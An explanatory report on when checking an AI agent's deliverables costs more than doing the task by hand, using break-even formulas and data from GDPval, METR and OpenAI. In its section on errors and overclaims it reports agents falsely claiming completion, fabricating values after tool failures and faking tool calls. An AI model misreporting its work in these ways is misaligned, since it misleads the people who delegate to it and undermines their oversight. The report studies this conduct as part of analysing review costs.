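# When checking an AI agent's work costs more than doing it yourself

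## The choice between doing, checking and trusting

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps. It searches, opens files, runs code or fills in forms, then hands over a result with a short account of what it did. Either may be wrong, so whoever delegated the task has to decide whether to check the result, trust it, or set it aside and redo the work themselves. All three take time, and for some tasks, checking the agent's work takes a person longer than doing the task from scratch.

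*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who each have to produce a one-page brief on three companies, with figures from the companies' filings. The job takes ninety minutes by hand, but both start with a draft from the same model. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, is satisfied with it and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster but sends out two wrong figures that somebody else will have to deal with.

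### Four ways to get the brief written

The *deliverable* is what the agent hands over at the end, in this case the brief. A *defect* is a fault, such as a wrong figure, that would make the task's owner send the deliverable back. An *overclaim* is a report that the task is done, or done well, when it is not. The remaining terms are quantities, with times in minutes.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the brief |
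|---|---|---|
| H | Doing time: what a person needs to do the task unaided | 90 |
| M | Agent cost: the agent's running time, or its price in the same unit | 6 |
| V | Checking time: what a person needs to check one deliverable | 27 |
| R | Repair cost: fixing a defect that a check finds | 10 |
| c | Escape cost: dealing with a defect that gets through | 600 |
| w | Acceptance rate: share of all tasks on which the deliverable is good enough to use | 80% |
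| o | Overclaim rate: share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes | 50% |
| d | Defect rate among deliverables that the agent reports as done | 11% |
| a | Audit rate: share of those success claims that get a full check | 20% |

Lijo stipulated all the times and did not measure them on a real analyst. Checking the brief's nine figures (revenue, net income and operating margin for each company) at three minutes a lookup gives V = 27. M = 6 is all the time the second analyst spent, including the instructions and one quick read. The values of w, o and a are round numbers for illustration.

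The value of d follows from w and o. Out of 100 briefs, 80 are good and 20 are not. The agent admits failure on 10 of the 20 and reports the other 10 as done. So 90 briefs arrive with a claim of success, 10 of them defective, and d = 10/90, about 11%. In general

d = (1 − w)o / (w + (1 − w)o).

The formula assumes that an agent always reports success when it succeeds, which is close to true. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, three systems reported success on 88% to 98% of the attempts that had succeeded.

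Now take a brief that the agent reports as done, and assume that a full check finds any defect.

- **Do it yourself.** This costs H, 90 minutes. People get figures wrong too, so treating hand-made work as clean flatters this course a little.
- **Delegate and check everything.** The cost is M + V + dR, or 6 + 27 + 1, about 34 minutes.
- **Delegate and spot-check.** With one brief in five getting a full check and the rest going out on the agent's word, the average is M + a(V + dR) + (1 − a)dc, about 65 minutes.
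- **Delegate and trust.** The cost is M + dc, or 6 + 67, about 73 minutes. Only six of them show up on the analyst's own clock.

Somebody also has to write the briefs for the 10 admitted failures by hand, which adds about nine minutes to the average brief under each of the three courses that involve delegating.

If briefs are all alike and the only aim of checking is to fix them, it is best to check either all of them or none, because the average time falls in a straight line from 73 minutes at a = 0 to 34 at a = 100%. Checking every brief becomes the better choice once d(c − R) exceeds V, which happens here at a defect rate of about 4.6%. The case for spot-checking therefore has to rest on the other things a check can do.

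In practice people drift towards trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes this to computing power steadily lowering the cost of automating a task while the cost of expert checking stays high, which creates pressure to skip the check. Clifford, who co-founded a company that sells AI tools, describes the same pressure among programmers in the post *Agentics*. When a task is hard both to do and to verify, they are tempted to run the agent repeatedly in the hope that one attempt comes out right. They then face an equally hard job of verification without having built any understanding of the code. Some people check only in part. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found them settling for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passing tests as a guarantee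 that the code was right.

### Why checking can take longer than doing

For the brief, V is less than a third of H. For other work, V can exceed H. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower than people who worked without it, partly because verifying and correcting the output often took longer than doing the job by hand. It also notes that the people who automated whole tasks tended to have less expertise, so checking does not explain all of the slowdown.

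Checking is hard in large part because the checker lacks context. An analyst who builds the brief by hand learns along the way that one filing lists quarterly and year-to-date figures side by side. Someone who sees only the finished page has to discover this before they can tell whether a figure is right. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on delegating research to agents, uses the example of a 200-line script to argue that reviewing another person's script takes more concentration than writing your own. The reviewer must reconstruct the logic before judging it, while the writer comes to understand it by writing the script. The paper doesn't measure this, but the argument fits what reviewers do. In most of the reviews that *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) examined, the reviewer built context before inspecting the code. Reviewers needed less of this when they had helped plan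 the change.

With an agent, there has often been no shared planning, and there is no colleague to ask. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI-written code arrives without a rationale, so the reviewer has to work out the intent as well as the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written changes, also links the extra effort to missing context. Its respondents had to build the case for trusting a change from nothing, where a familiar author's track record would have supplied much of it, though they used no more kinds of check than they did for human work. The survey did not measure time, so it cannot show that reviews took longer overall.

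People also acquire less of the context by reading work than by doing it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small browser game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code, although they could inspect each edit before accepting it. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, so the gap is partly a result of not checking. A careful checker would presumably understand more but take longer.

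Other faults, such as two swapped digits in a revenue figure, stay hidden until somebody repeats the work. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer (a second model that checks the first one's deliverable) looked for seeded errors with a fixed allowance of one to nine lookups. It caught 89% of the errors in which the draft gave one company another company's figure, a mistake that leaves the same number on the page twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of each other type of error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes in its model that the first minutes of checking catch obvious errors, and that checking more deeply requires recomputing the results independently or bringing in an outside expert. In the extreme case, checking means doing the whole task again, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers.

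When a task has one right answer, checking it should never take much longer than doing it, because the checker can redo the task and compare the results. This doesn't work for essays, because two competent people will write different ones, and the differences don't show whether either is good. Wei gives the example of fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it because the writer can put down whatever they believe, while the checker has to find support for every statement.

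Omissions are harder still to catch. A missing ninth figure leaves a visible blank in the brief, but the page looks complete without a note that one company has restated its revenue. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes the same distinction for legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling case that it omits, and Williams concludes that the only way to find the gap is to redo the research. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the problem in AI reviewers of clinical notes. Across eight designs, the reviewers scored a flawed note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. Detection improved when the reviewer first listed the facts in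 the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. This repeats much of the note-taker's work but not all of it, so it is slightly too strong to say that omissions can be found only by redoing the work. People may also notice omissions better than AI reviewers do, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as outright errors.

A sudoku is easy to check because the rules are all the context a person needs, checking the rows, columns and boxes doesn't repeat the search, and an empty square is easy to see. A computer-checked proof is almost as easy to check. Cook explains in *Automation and Validation* that an AI can produce a bad proof, but a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq will reject it. A person still has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Cook recalls collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee held only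 for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

A literature review has all of these difficulties at once. Each summary needs comparison with a paper, and there is no list of the papers that the review should have included. Its prose form makes checking harder still. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that prose leaves out the writer's unstated assumptions and the record of which claim rests on which, so every checker has to rebuild them. With a strategy memo, it may not even be clear what a correct answer would look like. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far a machine can check them. It puts product strategy in the worst category, where a person has to supply both the specification and the verification. Standard reports are in a milder category,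 with little novelty but still a need for human review. The brief belongs there too, and it is an easy case because each figure can be traced to a particular filing.

### Errors, overclaims and lies

A wrong operating margin in the brief is an error, whatever the agent says about it. If the agent adds that it could not find one company's operating income and had to estimate, it has made an error but has not overclaimed. If it reports the brief as finished, it has done both. It has lied deliberately only if it had the truth available and reported otherwise in order to mislead.

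Many overclaims need no such explanation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to have the same indexes. The agent's two tests passed and it reported that everything was complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signalled the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported it honestly. Sometimes the cause is unclear. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found agents in simulated environments reporting success after making no progress, which fits both misjudging the situation and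 using the report as a default way to end the episode.

The person with the brief does not have to settle the question of intent, because neither w nor o has a term for it, and so d doesn't either. A wrong margin takes the same 27 minutes to look for, and the loss is the same 600 if it escapes. But an overclaim hides something the reader could otherwise have learned without checking, which is that part of the work was not done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files containing planted defects. Agents that admitted to leaving files unread missed 76.8% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. The honest reviews missed more, but their readers knew they were incomplete.

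Smyth and colleagues use "overclaim" more narrowly, to mean a report that the agent's own record of actions contradicts. If an agent says it opened all three filings but opened only two, it has overclaimed in their sense, but it adds nothing to o if it still got every figure right. *CodeActionBench* measures success claims on failed attempts, which is the same as o.

An agent's intent affects what it will do next and what a checker can use as evidence. An agent that wants to hide a fault may also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

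### What a check is for

The obvious reason to check is to correct the work at hand. For the brief, a check takes 27 minutes and saves about 66 minutes on average, given by d(c − R).

Checking a sample of briefs can also help the analyst estimate d. The sample must be random, because someone who checks the briefs that look odd will fix more errors per hour but overestimate the defect rate. Knowing d can change how much checking is worthwhile. In the experiment by Lijo, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, far better than the 80% in the table. If those count as independent trials, which Lijo calls generous, the error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and at that rate a full check of every brief is no longer worthwhile. Similarly, Williams reports that American Bar Association guidance allows a lawyer to verify less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis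 for relying on the tool. Williams is sceptical that statistics can help, since a generated document is one particular piece of writing and not a draw from a known population. That objection seems to hold for a one-off appeal, but not for the fortieth quarterly brief from the same template.

The third purpose is to change what the agent does in future. Between colleagues, this takes almost no extra effort. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes review feedback as a main channel for passing on a project's norms. An agent may not retain a correction beyond the current session unless somebody adds it to instructions that the agent will read next time. Developers have more influence because their checks can feed into training, but this can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only the final report may prefer a false claim of completeness to an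 honest admission of a gap, and so teach the model to overclaim. OpenAI has trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the reviews they had left incomplete. Ordinary users can change an agent's behaviour through the prompt. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut false answers by a factor of about ten. An analyst who finds the same fault in two audits has good reason to add such a sentence.

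## Working out the break-even for one task

Someone who means to check everything an agent hands over still has to decide whether to use the agent at all. Suppose they let it try once, review the result, and do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Every attempt costs M + V. A share w of attempts succeed, and the other 1 − w leave the whole task still to do, so the expected time is

M + V + (1 − w)H.

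Doing the task unaided takes H. Delegating is faster when M + V + (1 − w)H < H, which simplifies to

w > (M + V)/H.

An attempt takes M + V minutes and saves H minutes if the work is accepted, so the *break-even acceptance rate* is (M + V)/H. For the analyst's brief, it is (6 + 27)/90, or 37%. The agent's 80% is well above that, and the expected time is 33 + 0.2 × 90 = 51 minutes. (This is longer than the earlier figures for a fully checked brief because every failure now requires a complete rewrite instead of a ten-minute repair.) If checking takes longer than doing the task, the break-even rate is above 100%, and no agent is good enough to be worth a full check every time. The break-even rate is lower for an agent that reports some of its failures, since nobody needs to review those.

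In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph reaches nearly the same rule. He adds up the time to write a prompt, run the model and check the output, plus the model's price converted into time, and divides the total by P·H, where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the time a person needs to do the task. If the result is above 1, the agent takes more time than it saves. In Glyph's example, the task would take a person 45 minutes, and each attempt with the agent takes five minutes of prompt-writing, one of running and five of checking. The agent is just worth using if it needs four attempts on average to succeed (0.98), but not if it needs five (1.22).

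Glyph expects people to misjudge both inputs in the agent's favour. People remember a prompt that saved four hours better than ten minutes lost on a useless answer, so they overestimate the success rate and forget much of the time they spent checking. Glyph advises measuring both and setting a time limit before starting.

### GDPval's figures for 2025

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for professional work in *GDPval*. The paper's benchmark, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' deliverables with the professional's,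 without being told which was which.

The paper uses H for the time it takes to do a task, as this report does. Its R is review time, which this report calls V, not repair cost. On the 220 tasks, H averages 404 minutes and V averages 109. At median wages, that is $361 of an expert's time to do a task and $86 to review it. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task. The paper uses the model's win rate against the professional as w.

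Measured in time, the break-even rate for GPT-5 is (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28%. Measured in money, it is 24%, because an hour of reviewing costs about $47 and an hour of doing the task costs about $54.

| Model (2025) | w | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
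| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means the expert would have been faster working alone. GPT-4o is well below 1 and wastes time, o4-mini is just above 1 and roughly breaks even, and GPT-5 saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. If the time spent reviewing and redoing work weren't counted, GPT-5 would look 90 times faster than the expert.

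### Trying again after a failure

In the columns for repeated tries, the person keeps asking for a new draft until one passes. If every attempt has the same chance w of passing, this takes 1/w attempts on average and costs (M + V)/w. That is less than H when w > (M + V)/H, which is the same threshold as for a single try.

Someone who gives up after n failures and does the task by hand spends, on average,

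H + (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × ((M + V)/w − H).

The last bracket is negative above the threshold and positive below it, and the factor in front of it grows with n, so more tries magnify the time a single try saves or adds. Retrying until a draft passes takes about 880 minutes with GPT-4o, more than twice as long as doing the job yourself, and about 290 minutes with GPT-5.

Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the models, because people improve their prompts after a failure and get quicker at reviewing the same task. But a failure is also evidence that the model can't do the task. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second try would then only add another review, and the speedup of 1.12 would fall to 0.94. The single-try figure is safer to plan with, unless the review has turned up something specific to put in the next prompt.

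### The same calculation for 2026 models

By April 2026 the win rates were far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the share of GDPval comparisons that each model won or tied. The 2025 rates seem to include ties too. The paper defines w as how often graders rated the model's work better, but the news site CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure in the table above. If H and V stay the same and each model takes 4.5 minutes, as GPT-5 did, the new rates give the following results.

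| Model (2026) | w | Expected time, one try | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 min | 2.3× | 3.0× |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 182 min | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 193 min | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 246 min | 1.6× | 2.4× |

All four are far above the 28% threshold. In well under a year, delegating tasks like those in GDPval with a full review went from barely worthwhile to about twice as fast as working alone.

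The running time used here is probably too short, since newer agents often work for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026, gives about 75 minutes per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40 for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If GPT-5.5 took 75 minutes and the expert could do nothing else meanwhile, the break-even rate would be 46% and the speedup 1.6. Most people can do other work while an agent runs, in which case only the price of the run matters, not its length.

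The Astra page has no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark and scored Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would be expected to win roughly 44% of direct comparisons between the two. This doesn't give a value for w, which requires comparing Astra's work with what a professional would accept.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of model. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark drawn from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, on which the best model scored 12%. A benchmark score isn't an acceptance rate, but someone who could use only 12% of an agent's drafts, with reviews as long as those in GDPval, would be no better off than an expert using GPT-4o in 2025.

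### The ceiling on speedup

Even if an agent never fails, each task takes M + V when somebody reviews everything the agent produces. The speedup therefore can't exceed H/(M + V), which is 404/113.5, or about 3.6, on GDPval's figures. An agent that worked instantly would raise this limit only to 3.7. Lijo compares the limit to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

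The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the break-even rate. If a task has a break-even rate of 50%, no agent can make it more than twice as fast as long as someone fully reviews every deliverable.

With GPT-5.5, review takes 109 of the 175 minutes in the table. A perfect model would raise the speedup from 2.3 to 3.6, while halving the review time with the same model would raise it to 3.4. For someone using a 2026 model on this kind of work, faster checking would therefore help almost as much as eliminating all the agent's remaining failures.

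### What a failed draft costs

The formula assumes the expert discards every failed draft and starts again. Often that would waste time, because the expert could fix the error, such as one wrong table in a report. Replacing the time for a full redo with the repair time R gives an expected time of M + V + (1 − w)R.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure the repair time, R, so Lijo argues that we can only put bounds on GPT-5's one-try speedup. It is 1.12 if every failed draft needs a complete redo and 3.56, the ceiling, if repairs take no time. With R halfway between those cases, at 202 minutes, it is 1.7. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's speedup is between 2.3 and 3.6, a narrower range because fewer of its drafts fail.

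If the repair time R is less than H − M − V, about 290 minutes here, there is no threshold, because delegating saves time at any acceptance rate. With repairs at 202 minutes, even GPT-4o would have given a speedup of 1.4. The 28% threshold applies to someone who can only start over when a draft fails, and even they may need less than the full 404 minutes because they have already read the reference files for the review. But some people will spend an hour trying to fix a hopeless draft before starting over, which pushes R above H. Lijo's lower bound leaves that case out.

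The break-even also depends on what counts as a failure. GDPval's w treats a draft as failed if the professional's version was better, which is a stricter test than whether the draft was usable. When other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, they called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and judged 23% to be better than the human's work. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% and its speedup 2.2, roughly what GPT-5.4 achieves under the stricter test. The right standard depends on whether the task's owner wants the best available version or just an acceptable one.

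### Testing the other assumptions

The experts estimated the doing times themselves, and other professionals in the same occupation reviewed the estimates. The paper's cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes, but its summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 569 minutes (9.49 hours) and a median of 300 minutes. If H is 569 and everything else stays the same, GPT-5's speedup is 1.24. If H is 300, it is 1.01, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 saved any time under these rules. GPT-5.5 still saves considerable time at both values, with speedups of 2.9 and 1.9.

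The paper's results come from multiplying the average failure rate by the average time to do a task by hand. But the models won most often on tasks of under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer, so failures are more common on the tasks that take longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks took 120 minutes and half took 688, with win rates of 50% and 28%. The averages would still be 404 minutes and 39%, but GPT-5's speedup would drop from 1.12 to 1.03. For a decision about one task, it is better to use that task's own H, V and w.

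The review times come from graders, whose job differs from a delegator's. Graders ranked two or more deliverables and wrote detailed justifications, often for a task they had never seen, which suggests that 109 minutes is too long for a delegator's review. But they could also compare the draft with a professional's version of the same work, which makes faults easier to spot, and they would not have to answer for anything they missed, so the figure could instead be too short. If the true figure were 60 minutes, the break-even rate would be 16% and the ceiling 6.3. If it were 200 minutes, they would be 51% and 2.0, and GPT-5 would have slowed the experts down. A team can get a better estimate by timing its own reviews.

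The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. GDPval's requests spell out the task in full, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. If writing that detail took half an hour that an expert working alone would not need to spend, the break-even rate would rise from 28% to 36%, close to GPT-5's 39%.

Professionals usually review their own work or have a supervisor do it, but the formula leaves out the time this takes, which biases the comparison against the agent. If the expert's version needed the same 109-minute review, doing the task by hand would take 513 minutes, the break-even rate would fall to 22%, and GPT-5's speedup would be 1.2.

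The assumption that should worry readers most is that reviewers make no mistakes. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so a reviewer will sometimes reject a good draft or pass a bad one. Suppose reviewers passed one in ten of GPT-5's failed drafts. About 6% of all tasks would then go out with a defect, and the 44 minutes saved per task would be lost if each defect took more than about 19 hours to deal with. With the same reviewers, the limit for GPT-5.5 would be about 260 hours, because it fails less often and saves more time per task.

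Some defects do that much harm. The experts marked roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses, or about one in 55 of all its drafts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes. If reviewers caught nine in ten of them, one would still get through about every 550 tasks. GPT-5 would save about 400 hours over those tasks, but a single wrong diagnosis could do more harm than that time is worth.

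## What measured review times and costs show

GDPval's 109 minutes is how long graders spent reviewing work on someone else's task. Few researchers have timed people checking work they had delegated themselves. Most studies compare how long the whole task takes with and without AI, which shows whether AI saved time but not how much of the time was spent checking.

### Developers working on their own code

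The best-known trial is by METR, a non-profit research institute that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 issues they planned to work on in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Developers took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

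METR also labelled 128 screen recordings, totalling 143 hours, to see how the developers spent their time. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time, according to a table of likely causes in METR's paper, reproduced in Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

If that share holds for all the issues on which METR allowed AI, checking explains only part of the slowdown. An issue that would take 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, and 9% of 119 is about 11 minutes. Without those 11 minutes, the issue would still have taken 108, so the other eight minutes of the slowdown must have come from something else, perhaps writing prompts and waiting for answers. The 9% covers checking and repair, so V alone was smaller.

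The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. By the break-even rule, getting and reading a suggestion has to take less than 44% of the time needed to write the same code by hand. These developers could write it quickly, having worked on their projects for five years on average, and they slowed down more on the issues they knew best. Someone who knows the work well has a small H, so a few minutes of checking use up more of the time the AI could save.

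The trial also recorded how long developers spent fixing their code after review, which is its closest measure of the defects they had missed. Lijo analysed METR's public data on the 230 issues where developers recorded this time, and found an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. Neither average includes the reviewers' own time. The difference is not statistically significant, since the 95% interval runs from 0.6 minutes less with AI to 12.1 minutes more. By chance, the AI issues were about 9% longer by the developers' own forecasts, but if fixing time grows in proportion, that explains less than one of the five extra minutes.

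The estimate depends on the method. The 19% is for a typical issue, but Lijo estimates that AI added 24% to the total hours, because a few AI issues took very long. Under a stricter method for small samples, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues, so a developer can't use the trial to decide which issues to delegate.

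Willison suspects that inexperience with Cursor, the AI code editor most of the developers used, caused much of the slowdown. Of the 16 developers, 56% had never used it before, and the one with more than 50 hours of practice got faster. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience than these. One developer's result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Cursor taking a long time to learn.

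### Why METR's follow-up gave no reliable estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures a bad proxy for the real effect.

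The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

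A few missing tasks like that can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

The time measurements had become less reliable too. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. For some developers, the quality of the work differed with and without AI, for example in the amount of testing or documentation. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

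METR nevertheless thinks that AI had probably begun to speed these developers up by early 2026. The missing tasks were mostly ones where people expected AI to help a lot, so the raw estimate of time saved is more likely to be too low than too high. Participants also said in interviews that they were faster. That is weak evidence on its own, because the first group badly misjudged its speed, but the missing tasks are reason enough to think a speedup is likely. Its size is unknown. It is also unclear whether checking got quicker, because the same speedup could come from agents making fewer mistakes or from developers checking less carefully.

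METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried out a design that lets every participant use AI. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The comparison doesn't measure H, because nobody worked without AI. A script's running time is also unusually easy to check, so the gain may be smaller for a literature review or a strategy memo.

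### When the time saved comes back as repairs

All these trials stop timing when the worker finishes, or soon afterwards. Whether AI saved time overall also depends on what happens to the mistakes left in the work.

Lijo calculates when GPT-4 saves time overall from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 could do well. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but produced about 24 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. Dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors per task gives 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than that on average. Redoing the task takes 38 minutes, which leaves nine for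 discovering the error and dealing with anyone who had already relied on it.

Automated software tests catch only some of the problems that a project's maintainers care about. METR had agents from early 2025 attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because of gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low general quality. An automatic score would count such code as a success, but the person who delegated the task would still have to repair it. A benchmark's pass rate can therefore be well above w, though 18 tasks are too few to say by how much.

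### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI tracks the tasks that its researchers hand to agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded in each session, and the published success rates leave out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Those sessions may well include much of the work that is hardest to check, in which case the rates describe the work that is easier to check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks. The break-even formula assumes one review at the end, but someone who steps in halfway has been checking along the way. OpenAI counted these interventions but did not time them.

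The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If these rates stand in for w, they limit how long running the agent and checking its work can take before the task is no longer worth delegating. In October, the limit was 83 minutes for a three-hour task (46% of the three hours) and 126 minutes for a six-hour task. GDPval's break-even rate was 28%. Both March rates were below that and both October rates were above it, so with GDPval's review times, these tasks became worth delegating between March and October.

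The comparison is rough, because research may take longer to review than GDPval's tasks did, but a task that needed one intervention may still have saved time. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. That makes the figures a weaker measure of the models, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to delegate, because they benefit from a higher w whatever caused it.

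The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving complex code for running finished models. Checking a monitoring report is worthwhile even if it takes three quarters as long as doing the monitoring. For the code, if a failure means starting again, delegating stops saving time once running the agent and reviewing its work take a quarter as long as writing the code yourself.

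The Rundown AI also reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day supervising them would have had 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. The true figure must be lower, since researchers have other things to do. Agents need little supervision while they wait for experiments, but nobody could closely follow the rest of their work. In interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop".

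The agent's own cost can also be too large to ignore. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At GDPval's median wages, an eight-hour day of expert work costs about $430. OpenAI's researchers certainly earn more than that, and the company pays less than list price for its own models. But a smaller organisation whose staff used agents this heavily could easily spend more on the agents than on the people checking them.

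Some defects get through even in work meant for publication. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. One wrong sign invalidated an argument and the work that depended on it. In cases like this, c is far larger than R.

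### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on work that its employees do regularly. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

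In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that work by the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it. In November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

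By that standard, w is zero. Someone who redid every rejected task from scratch would lose all the time and money spent on trying the agent, so any saving depends on how long it takes to repair the agent's work instead.

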